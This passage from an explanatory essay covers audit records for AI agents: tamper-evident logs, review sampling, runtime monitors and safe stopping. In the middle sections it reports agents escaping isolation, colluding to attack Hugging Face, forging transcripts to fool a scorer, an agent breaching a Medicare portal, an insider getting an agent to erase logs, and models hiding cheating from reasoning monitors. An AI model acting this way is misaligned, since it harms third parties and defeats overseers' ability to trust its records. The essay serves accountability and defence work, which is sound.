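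Crosby and Wallach's log can need up to twice as many hashes, about 40 for a million records, because the tree keeps growing and their proofs also cover the newest entry. In their test with 80 million events, a complete proof took 3,100 bytes.

The auditor needs a second kind of proof as the log grows. Suppose she holds Monday's root and the company gives her Tuesday's. The company could have gone back to Sunday's tree and rebuilt the log from there, leaving out a payment. Every record in the new tree would still pass the inclusion test against Tuesday's root. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the log's operator prove that the new tree contains everything in the old one, unchanged and in the same order. This proof is also short, because the auditor only needs enough hashes to rebuild both roots.

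A chain would be enough if the company logged only its payments. At 40 payments a day, the log would take 68 years to reach a million records, and an auditor could download a whole year's 14,600. A tree becomes worthwhile if the company also logs everything the agent reads. At 2,000 price lookups an hour around the clock, the log would pass a million records in three weeks.

### False entries and missing ones

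A valid proof shows that a record has not changed since it entered the log, but not that the record was true. If a hijacked agent reports that an invoice came from the paper supplier and the software copies that into the log, the tree will preserve the false report unchanged. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious source can insert garbage, and they trust sources only to follow the procedure for submitting events.

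A proof also doesn't show that every event entered the log. A payment that bypassed the payment system, such as a purchase with a stored company card, would leave no gap in the tree. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that tools may act outside the boundary of an agent's monitoring. To find missing entries, the company has to compare the log with an independent record, such as a bank statement. If the statement has 41 payments and the log has 40, one payment bypassed the recorder.

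Exports raise a similar problem, because every record in an export can be genuine while others are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu require each export to state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine whether the export is complete, it has to report it as incomplete. Their own system failed to do this until they fixed it.

Someone must also check the hashes, or tampering will go unnoticed. An operator who knows that nobody will ever examine a particular root can tamper with everything beneath it. Crosby and Wallach conclude that every root needs some chance of being audited, and they assume at least one honest auditor. The auditor can check only a sample, because an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught eventually.

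### Copies outside the company

A thief who controls both the log and the key that signs it can change a record, recalculate every later hash and sign the new version. The altered log will pass any test that uses only the company's own data. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their own signed ledger has this weakness. The ledger can't prevent such a rewrite, but anyone who holds an earlier export could prove that it happened.

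An outside copy of the root is therefore essential. If the company sent its latest root to an accounting firm every hour, the thief could rewrite only the entries made since the last copy, which at this agent's rate limit means at most 20 payments. A year of hourly copies would take up only about 280 kilobytes.

Different outsiders should also compare what they are shown, because the company could keep two versions of the log, showing one to its accountant and another to the supplier, and each version would look consistent. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the operator publish each root where everyone sees the same one, such as in a newspaper.

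A root proves that records are missing but can't restore them. If the thief wipes the whole log, the accounting firm will know that a log existed but not what it contained. The company also needs copies of the records, stored on a system that the agent and its operators can't erase.

### Keeping the agent away from its own log

A malicious insider can get an agent with broad write permissions to destroy logs simply by asking. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an update agent that installs security patches on a company's devices and has permission to write almost anywhere in their file systems. An insider asks it to patch every device and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent, another confused deputy, does both.

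To prevent this, the guidance recommends that operators run agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and that the software hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it. The purchasing agent has no business reason to delete a payment record, so the simplest rule is to give it no permission to do so.

For the purchasing agent, the policy check and the payment system should write the record, since they receive each request anyway. The agent can still contribute a signature. In Kaul and colleagues' design, the agent and the checking service both sign each receipt before it goes into a ledger that accepts only additions. The agent's signature makes it harder for the company to claim later that the agent never made the request, but it doesn't let the agent change what the service wrote.

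The company also has to decide what happens when the recorder breaks. A payment can wait, so the payment system should fail closed, blocking payments until it can record its decisions. But a driverless taxi moving at speed should not stop abruptly because its memory is full. If Oswal and Cadeddu's software refuses an undefined action and fails to record the attempt, the refusal still stands, because the worst result is a lost piece of information.

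### Recorders in aircraft, cars and robots

Machines had trustworthy recorders long before software agents existed. Flight data recorders were introduced on larger aircraft in 1958, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). The early ones stored little more than navigation data, the positions of control surfaces and the pilots' control inputs. Modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters, including the headings, speeds and altitudes selected on the autopilot. Investigators can compare these settings with the aircraft's recorded movements to distinguish what the crew asked for from what the aircraft did.

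Cars have had event data recorders for years. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which also require a data storage system (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A working-group presentation, *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), gives the purpose as establishing the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. Data on whether the person or the software was driving are the nearest equivalent to the "agent" and "principal" fields in a payment record. The UN working party accepted that the data could also help settle liability but did not make that the main goal, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

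These systems store two kinds of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. They log time-stamped events, such as the driving system switching on, leaving the conditions it was designed for or starting a fallback manoeuvre. Around a collision or another trigger, they also record a continuous series of measurements from the vehicle and its sensors.

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommends that the series cover the 5 seconds before an event, the same as an ordinary event data recorder, and up to a quarter of a second afterwards for impact and rollover sensors. SAE found no facts suggesting that a longer lead-up would change any crash analysis, but by its own account nobody had yet deployed the technology commercially. A quarter of a second is enough to measure an impact, but not to see whether the car then braked, stayed put or drove on.

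An April 2026 correction to the UN draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the negotiators amended the recording specifications again before finishing the regulation in June, so this 14-second window may not match the final regulation. A recording that short would also miss an earlier cause, such as a wrong map update that morning, so the maker needs other records to trace it.

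Winfield and Jirotka proposed an equivalent recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that investigators need one to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public is unlikely to trust robots without it. The 2022 paper turned the idea into a draft standard for social robots, which interact directly with people. The recorder stores sensor readings, the commands sent to each motor and the position the motor reached. An investigator could see whether a robot's arm hit someone because the software told it to move there or because the motor overshot. Another field holds a code for the robot's decision and the reason for it.

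Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues admit that one use they hope for breaks this rule, because a robot must read its own recorder to answer "Why did you just do that?"

The draft is weaker than the purchasing agent's record in some ways. Its only required fields of operational data are times, the record's size and a checksum. The decision and its reason are optional, so a robot could comply without recording any decisions. The checksum uses a non-cryptographic hash, which catches accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum. The recorder also overwrites its oldest records once its memory is full. This is acceptable for accidents, because people notice them at once and can remove the recorder. The purchasing agent's records would need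 to be kept longer, because a supplier might not discover a fraud for months.

### Common formats

When several agents work on one payment, each may keep its own log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a faulty payment that results from decisions by separate planning, retrieval and execution agents. In its example, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the error. The Centre recommends a unified log of everything agents send one another. At a minimum, every log should use the same identifier for the payment so that the company can combine the records.

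OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many software teams already use, provides much of this. It links the steps of a request into a trace, so an engineer can follow a payment from the LLM's output through each tool call to the bank. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of details such as the model and the tool. They are mainly for finding faults and measuring performance, so the trace is closer to an event log than to a decision record. A company would probably have to add its own fields for the authority relied on, the rule version and the approver.

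ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, aims to set common requirements and a shared model of the information to log. A shared format would help most when records pass between companies. Winfield and colleagues argue that a shared format for robots would let investigators use one set of tools on machines from different makers, and that manufacturers could sell general-purpose recorders. But a standard format can also become a minimum that companies meet while leaving many fields empty. In the draft by Winfield and colleagues, for example, the decision field is optional.

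### What storage costs

If each payment record takes 200 kilobytes, including its invoice and other inputs, 40 a day come to only about 3 gigabytes a year. Saving everything the agent reads would take far more space, about 1.75 terabytes a year at 2,000 pages an hour and 100 kilobytes a page. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping that year's worth would cost $35 a month, which is modest for a company that spends $4,000 a day through the agent.

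Much of this material is repetitive. If the agent consults the same price list 40 times, the company can store the list once and put its hash in each record, which also proves which edition the agent read. The time people spend reading the records is probably a bigger problem than storage. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, long chains of reasoning and large contexts make agent logs bulky, loosely structured and hard to extract anything useful from. A few well-chosen fields per decision, with the bulky inputs stored separately, should be much easier to search.

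Processing speed is unlikely to be a constraint. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, fast enough to log a day of the company's payments in under a second.

If a taxi's cameras produce 10 megabytes a second, a 16-hour day of footage takes 576 gigabytes, while a 14-second clip takes 140 megabytes. Continuously overwriting the memory and saving only the seconds around a trigger makes the recorder affordable. But someone has to choose the triggers in advance, and a near miss that sets none of them off leaves no images.

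### Personal data and trade secrets

Replaying a decision requires its original inputs, but these often include personal data that a company should not keep. An invoice may contain a sole trader's home address. The draft robot standard has fields for camera frames and microphone recordings, which a social robot may capture in someone's living room. The law can require a company to delete such data, which is harder to do if every deletion from the log looks like tampering.

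The usual remedy is to put only a hash of the sensitive material in the log and keep the material elsewhere, so that the company can delete an invoice without changing the log. But hashing alone does not hide short data. An ordinary computer could hash all 100 million possible eight-digit bank account numbers within minutes and find the one that matches. The software should therefore add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and delete that value together with the invoice.

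Crosby and Wallach offer a way to delete log entries themselves. When an entry is added, its source can flag it as important, and the flag becomes part of the hashes above it in the tree. Any branch that contains a flagged entry is then flagged too. After the agreed period, the operator can delete an unflagged branch and keep only the hash at its top. An auditor can verify from the remaining hashes that the deleted branch contained no flagged entries. The company might flag refused payments and changes of bank details, and let the rest expire. The method depends on entries being flagged correctly when they are added, and nobody can replay a decision once its inputs have been deleted.

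A company can let outsiders check some of its records while keeping the rest private. If the paper supplier disputes one payment, the company can send that record and its 640-byte proof without revealing what it pays other suppliers. For broader audits, Crosby and Wallach suggest storing extra information in the tree, such as the largest transaction in each branch. An accountant could then request every payment over $400 and verify that the company had left none out, without seeing the smaller payments.

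Some secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. An outsider needs the rules to replay the policy check, but a dishonest supplier who learned that payments under $200 to known suppliers skip the delivery check would send bills for $199. A developer may also refuse to disclose a model's hidden instructions or the details of a version. An independent auditor bound to confidentiality could replay the check and report only the result, but the supplier would then have to trust the auditor.

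## Reviewing records and what they cannot show

The company can use the purchasing agent's records in three ways. Software can check each record as it arrives and alert a buyer to anything suspicious. This can interrupt a theft in progress, but only if someone thought of the pattern beforehand. A buyer can also check a sample of past payments every month, which can reveal unexpected faults and show how common they are. After a loss, an investigator can work back through the records to explain that one harm in depth, though by then the money has usually gone.

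Because the rolling budget renews every day, an alert within minutes is far more useful than a review at the end of the month. But most alerts are false because harmful payments are rare. At the 0.5% rate assumed earlier, 73 of the agent's 14,600 payments a year are harmful. If the software flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones, the buyer gets about 66 real alerts and 290 false ones a year. That is roughly one alert a day, and about four out of five are false. A buyer who clicks through approval prompts by habit will probably treat alerts the same way.

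### How many decisions to sample

If a share p of all decisions is bad, a random sample of n decisions contains at least one bad one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the purchasing agent, p is 1 in 200. A payment picked at random has a 99.5% chance of being harmless, and the chance that 100 of them are all harmless is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A sample of 100 therefore has only about a 39% chance of including a harmful payment.

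| Payments checked | Chance of finding at least one harmful payment | Time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 78% | 15 hours |
| 598 | 95% | 30 hours |
| 919 | 99% | 46 hours |

These figures apply only if the reviewer recognises every harmful payment. A reviewer who catches 80% of them needs to check 748 payments for a 95% chance of catching at least one, and a reviewer who catches 40% needs to check 1,497.

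Even a successful sample leaves most harmful payments undiscovered. A sample of 598 would include about three of a year's 73 harmful payments and miss the other 70. The sample does let the company estimate how often payments cause harm. If all 598 are harmless, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 200.

Random samples are also poor at finding a short burst of harm. The attacker who got the agent to pay a false supplier ten times did so on one Sunday. If those were the only bad payments that year, a random sample of 598 payments would include at least one of them about a third of the time.

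### Looking where the risk is higher

The company can find harmful payments with fewer checks by concentrating on the payments most likely to be harmful. Suppose 5% of payments go to new suppliers, follow a change of bank details or take place outside office hours, and this group contains 60% of the harmful ones. Within the group, 6% of payments are harmful, so checking 49 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, about a twelfth of the number needed when sampling from all payments.

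The remaining 40% of harmful payments look ordinary, such as a regular supplier's bills with $10 added to each. Outside the high-risk group only about 1 payment in 475 is harmful, so 100 checks there would have just a 19% chance of finding one. Without those checks, however, the company could never discover that its 60% was a bad guess, and an attacker who learned the high-risk criteria could avoid meeting them. About 70 checks in the high-risk group and 30 at random from the rest seems sensible, though I would not read much into the exact split.

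Random sampling is not useful for finding rare events at the scale at which an AI developer operates. To have a 95% chance of finding a kind of misconduct that occurs in one run in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million runs. They have to search for particular signs instead, so they will mostly find the kinds of misconduct they anticipated.

### Whether the records can answer the question

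A reviewer can judge a payment only if the record contains the necessary facts. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how easily someone could mistake having records for having sufficient evidence. The benchmark has 64 invented cases, one for each combination of eight record formats and eight conditions. The formats include activity traces, signed delegation chains and logs of blocked tool calls. The evidence is complete in one condition, but in the other seven something is missing or contradictory: the delegation, the applicable rule, the model version, or everything except the final action.

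For each case, the benchmark asks eight questions about one decision.

- Who acted?
- On whose authority?
- What did the agent request, and what did the system allow or carry out?
- Which rule applied?
- What was the decision based on?
- Which data and tools did it touch?
- Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use?
- How strongly can anyone verify the answers?

The evidence counts as sufficient only if it answers every question that matters to the case. By design, that is true of just 8 of the 64 cases.

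| Test of the evidence | Cases it called sufficient | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the decision exists | 56 | 48 |
| A record in a valid format exists | 56 | 48 |
| A ledger entry or similar signed record exists | 40 | 32 |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0 |
| The format's own validator passes | 8 | 0 |
| Solozobov's scorer, which checks each question | 8 | 0 |

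The ledger row applies to the purchasing agent. If the software never stored the rule version, an auditor can use a tamper-evident log to prove that nobody has changed the record and still not know why the payment went through. None of the three simplest tests detected any case with a missing rule, a missing delegation or conflicting identities.

The scorer performed less well than its zero suggests. Two stricter but still simple tests did equally well on the overall verdict. The scorer's advantage is that it identifies which question the evidence fails to answer, but it judged only 56.25% of the individual questions correctly. It was right a quarter of the time on what the agent requested and what the system allowed.

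Solozobov wrote the cases, the labelling rules and the scorer, so an independent set of cases could give different results. The error rates also depend on the mix of sufficient and deficient cases. A test that labelled every case sufficient would be wrong 87.5% of the time because 56 of the cases are deficient. The benchmark shows that the mistake is possible and easy to make, but it does not estimate how often real companies make it.

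### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

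The investigators had unusually rich records: more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards its next step. The investigators could follow an idea from one agent to the next by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

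OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This was a sample by risk, and it favoured agents already known to have done something wrong. It later added nearly 1,200 transcripts, with some overlap, from agents that had used the message board at all, and METR substantially revised its report. To check the coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. (A sample of 100 can't do much better than that. Even if every message had a match, up to about 3% of all messages could still lack one.)

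The records give a fairly firm outline of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

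The agents' motives are less certain. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. In a set of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work, so both motives were clearly present. The evidence for which motive was primary is weaker. An AI model judged it to be the scorer for about 60 of the agents, but the investigators did not have time to check the model's classifications closely.

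Investigators outside OpenAI had their own records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, which the company recovered from a server the agents had used and compared with its own platform logs. Records that match are stronger evidence than either set alone. Matching records was also how the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

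### What the investigators could not settle

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contain forged results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The forgeries METR found were small, obvious tests, but a good forgery would be hard to notice, and the investigators could not rule out having missed some.

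OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with forged results in the transcripts it gave to METR, unless its graders and monitors use a different copy.

Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. Some agents had communicated outside the message board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on July 20, agents had gained enough control of its host system to delete or edit messages, though METR thinks it unlikely that they did so to any important extent. METR also never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

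Analysing the records introduced further errors. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The same model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart, invented differences between two datasets and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not say clearly that an agent had been plainly deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but doubted they would have detected any.

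The terms of access limited the inquiry too. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full inquiry that covers root causes could take weeks or months.

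### Warnings before the attack

Better records would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had warnings and did not act on them fully. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to this, and OpenAI's report gives the details. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission. On June 27 staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on July 4, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. However, incident managers did not understand how significant the message board was, and testing resumed on July 7, four days before the attack peaked.

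Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data were affected. The investigation that led to OpenAI's own agents began only after a further alert on July 19.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. If false alarms are common, as they were in the purchasing agent example, the rule will disrupt harmless work.

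### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives some of the dates.

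| Period | Delay | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 to August 11 | 54 days | OpenAI had records of the run, but nobody had identified the breach in them |
| August 11 to September 10 | 30 days | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox for security tips |
| September 11 to 15 | 4 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, checked the report and told the national cyber security agency |

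Review failed to find the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI eventually found it by going back over its records of earlier runs, so the evidence must have existed all along. But that review covered billions of runs, and a random sample would almost certainly have missed this one. A live alert for agents that get past an outside website's restrictions might have caught it in June.

OpenAI failed to report the incident for the next 30 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia examine its own logs a month earlier. The government then added further delays, and the prime minister's office did not hear until nine days after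 the email.

The Australian portal's operator did not notice the intrusion, and according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Missing records may be part of the reason. Either the government's systems did not log the agent's activity or nobody looked at the logs.

OpenAI also reported that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. That finding is less reassuring if its records were incomplete. Dubach makes the same point about the other case in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Even if the reviewed logs show no bulk extraction, data may have left by a route they don't cover. The portal's own logs would be a better test if they go back to June.

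### Written reasoning as evidence

METR based much of what it concluded about the agents' motives on their chains of thought. From the action logs alone, agents that downloaded private datasets would appear to be searching for answers. Their reasoning shows that many hoped to learn about the scorer. It also shows that they knew they were breaking the rules, which could not be established from their commands. OpenAI likewise found its models "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders.

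Nothing guarantees that the reasoning a model writes mentions what actually determined its action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, such as a remark attributed to a professor. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old by now, and multiple-choice questions need little reasoning. A model that has to plan a long attack may have to write more of the plan down. Still, the result means that if a model's reasoning doesn't mention a motive, this is only weak evidence that the motive was absent.

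Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, also in 2025, penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The agents in the Hugging Face case seemed unconcerned that anyone would read their reasoning, even while they were forging the rest of the transcript. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, the reasoning was good evidence partly because nobody had penalised the models for it during training.

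Reasoning can also be sincere but mistaken. The agents tried hard to fool a transcript check that OpenAI had never set up. Their reasoning explains the tampering well, but an investigator who relied on it to learn how the test worked would have misunderstood the test.

An investigator can treat the text like a witness statement and check it against records that the model did not write. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner, asked the other agents for consent, received a veto and then wrote that it would not send the email. The messages on the board confirm the request and the veto. An admission such as "outside intended scope" deserves more weight than an innocent explanation, since a model trained to look well behaved is less likely to produce it. If the purchasing agent wrote that it chose a supplier for its low price, the auditor can check the stored price lists. If another supplier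 was cheaper, the stated reason is wrong, though the lists may not show the real one.

Monitoring the reasoning live could be more valuable than reading it afterwards. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. The company made this claim after studying the incident, and a useful monitor must also avoid false alarms during ordinary work. Monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down what they intend. The purchasing agent's company should therefore store the reasoning and let software scan it, but keep the cap, the budget and the comparison with the bank statement, which do not depend on what the model writes.

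## Safe stopping in vehicles and other machines

The company can simply switch off its purchasing agent, but switching off a moving machine can do more harm than the original fault. The machine's designers have to choose in advance where it should end up after a failure and make sure enough of it keeps working to get there.

### Trains, aircraft and cars

A train can usually stop safely where it is, because signals keep other trains off that stretch of track. In the common type of air brake, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. This design is fail-safe, meaning that the failure itself brings the machine to a safe state. But the right state depends on the circumstances. For example, a burning train should not stop in a tunnel.

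An airliner at cruising height cannot immediately reach a safe state, so it has to be fail-operational, which means it keeps working after a failure, perhaps less well, until it can land safely. Aircraft makers therefore install more engines, hydraulic circuits and flight computers than a normal flight needs.

A car can stop within seconds, but it can't safely remain in a live lane. A driverless car therefore has to be fail-operational for a short time, with brakes, steering and sensors that keep working after a fault until it reaches the roadside.

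| Machine | If everything switches off | Safe state | How long it must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | The brakes apply | Stationary on protected track | Hardly at all |
| Car in a live lane | It coasts or halts among moving traffic | Parked out of traffic | Seconds to minutes |
| Aircraft | It glides at best | On the ground | Up to several hours |

### A simple backup for a complex controller

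Backup parts protect a machine when one part breaks, but not when every copy has the same design error. This matters for neural networks, which may drive well but are hard to verify in advance. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to use such components safely. His design, Simplex, combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008).

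According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. In Simplex, a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine, with a simple, trusted controller as a backup. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge. The backup doesn't have to do the whole job, so a taxi's might only be able to brake.

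The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the recovery region as the set of states from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The monitor switches at the edge of the recovery region.

Suppose a taxi is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup can brake at 5 m/s², and half a second passes before the brakes take effect. The distance it needs is

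distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The taxi travels 15 m/s × 0.5 s = 7.5 m during the delay and 225 ÷ 10 = 22.5 m while braking, a total of 30 m. The monitor can leave the neural network in control while the taxi has more than 30 m of free road. Once less than 30 m remains, even a perfect backup will hit the obstacle. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the taxi moves 1.5 m between checks, so the monitor should hand over to the backup at 31.5 m to leave enough room to stop.

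The calculation is simple enough to verify, but the monitor needs a source for its numbers. The table shows what happens if one of its assumptions is wrong and it hands over control when it calculates that exactly 30 m remains.

| Error | Consequence | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | The taxi stops just in time | 0 |
| The sensor reads 5 m too far | Only 25 m remains | 25 km/h |
| The delay is a full second | The taxi needs 37.5 m | 31 km/h |
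| A wet road halves the braking rate | The taxi needs 52.5 m | 38 km/h |
| The sensors miss the obstacle | The monitor never hands over | 54 km/h |

The monitor's logic is correct in every row, so proving it correct would not have prevented any of these crashes. If the monitor uses the same cameras as the neural network, one missed obstacle can make both fail, so the monitor should have a separate way of measuring the free distance.

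Designers can also assume the worst braking rate, but the monitor would then intervene at 52.5 m even on a dry road and would often brake unnecessarily. Reducing the taxi's speed in the rain is probably better, because at 11 m/s (40 km/h) it can stop within 30 m even on the wet road. This limits the taxi's authority before anything goes wrong and makes it easier for the backup to stop the taxi safely.

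Like the purchasing agent's policy check, the monitor is a simple program that checks a complex one. When the policy check blocks a payment, the money stays where it is, but a taxi keeps moving after the monitor rejects a command, so the taxi also needs a backup.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, which supplements testing beforehand with software that checks a system's safety while it operates. In aircraft, the backup usually can't be to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

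F3269, an aviation standard practice from the standards organisation ASTM International, covers designs in which a complex function can influence the aircraft's behaviour while a monitor checks that the aircraft stays within set bounds and a recovery function is ready to take over. Developers therefore mainly have to verify the monitor, the recovery function and the switch between the complex and recovery functions, all of which are simpler to verify than the complex function.

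Some designs don't need a backup that has been proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In such designs, the software keeps the last plan it has confirmed to be safe and falls back on it when it can't confirm a new one. The paper applies this method to groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the method provably prevented collisions.

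That result is encouraging, but it may not apply to street traffic. A few numbers, such as position, speed and heading, describe an aircraft's motion fairly well. A driverless taxi first has to identify the people in its camera images and predict what they might do, and its monitor can be no more reliable than those identifications and predictions.

Handing control back is another difficulty. Phan, Grosu and colleagues point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup stays in charge forever once it takes over. A taxi whose backup can only brake would then stand in the road until somebody collected it. Their design can return control to the neural network and retrain it after it produces an unsafe command. They applied it to a rover driving among obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

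Recent work continues to put learned controllers inside Simplex. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) combines a learned controller that adapts well with a conventional one that guarantees stability but may perform less well. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes two working systems and notes that engineers must design a new switching rule for each system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned controller's authority as lasting only while the monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. For manoeuvres more complicated than braking in a straight line, software can check those conditions by calculating which states the machine might reach in the next few moments, but it must finish the calculation before those moments pass.

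### The minimal risk condition

When an automated vehicle can't continue its trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. It might stop in a parking space, at the edge of the road or, if it can't reach anywhere better, in a lane still open to traffic.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the industry's standard definition of a minimal risk condition to set minimum requirements. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he considers a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, while it waits for remote help. The industry would normally class such a car as level 4, meaning its software can reach a minimal risk condition without a person. Smith says level 3, which relies on a person to take over, would arguably be more accurate.

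A minimum standard would rule out some bad stopping places, but the car would still have to choose among the rest. The safest choice depends on what has just happened, and the car may have failed because its software misinterpreted those events.

### Cruise in October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away at a green light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road ahead against the signal. Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, using a partly redacted investigation report that Cruise commissioned.

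1. A human driver in the next lane hit the woman at 21.7 mph and threw her into the taxi's path.
2. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Its software had lost track of her, and about half a second passed before it commanded hard braking. The taxi was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it struck her.
3. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath.
4. About 0.05 seconds later it set off again to pull out of the lane. It reached 7.7 mph and dragged her 20 feet before wheel slip triggered another stop.

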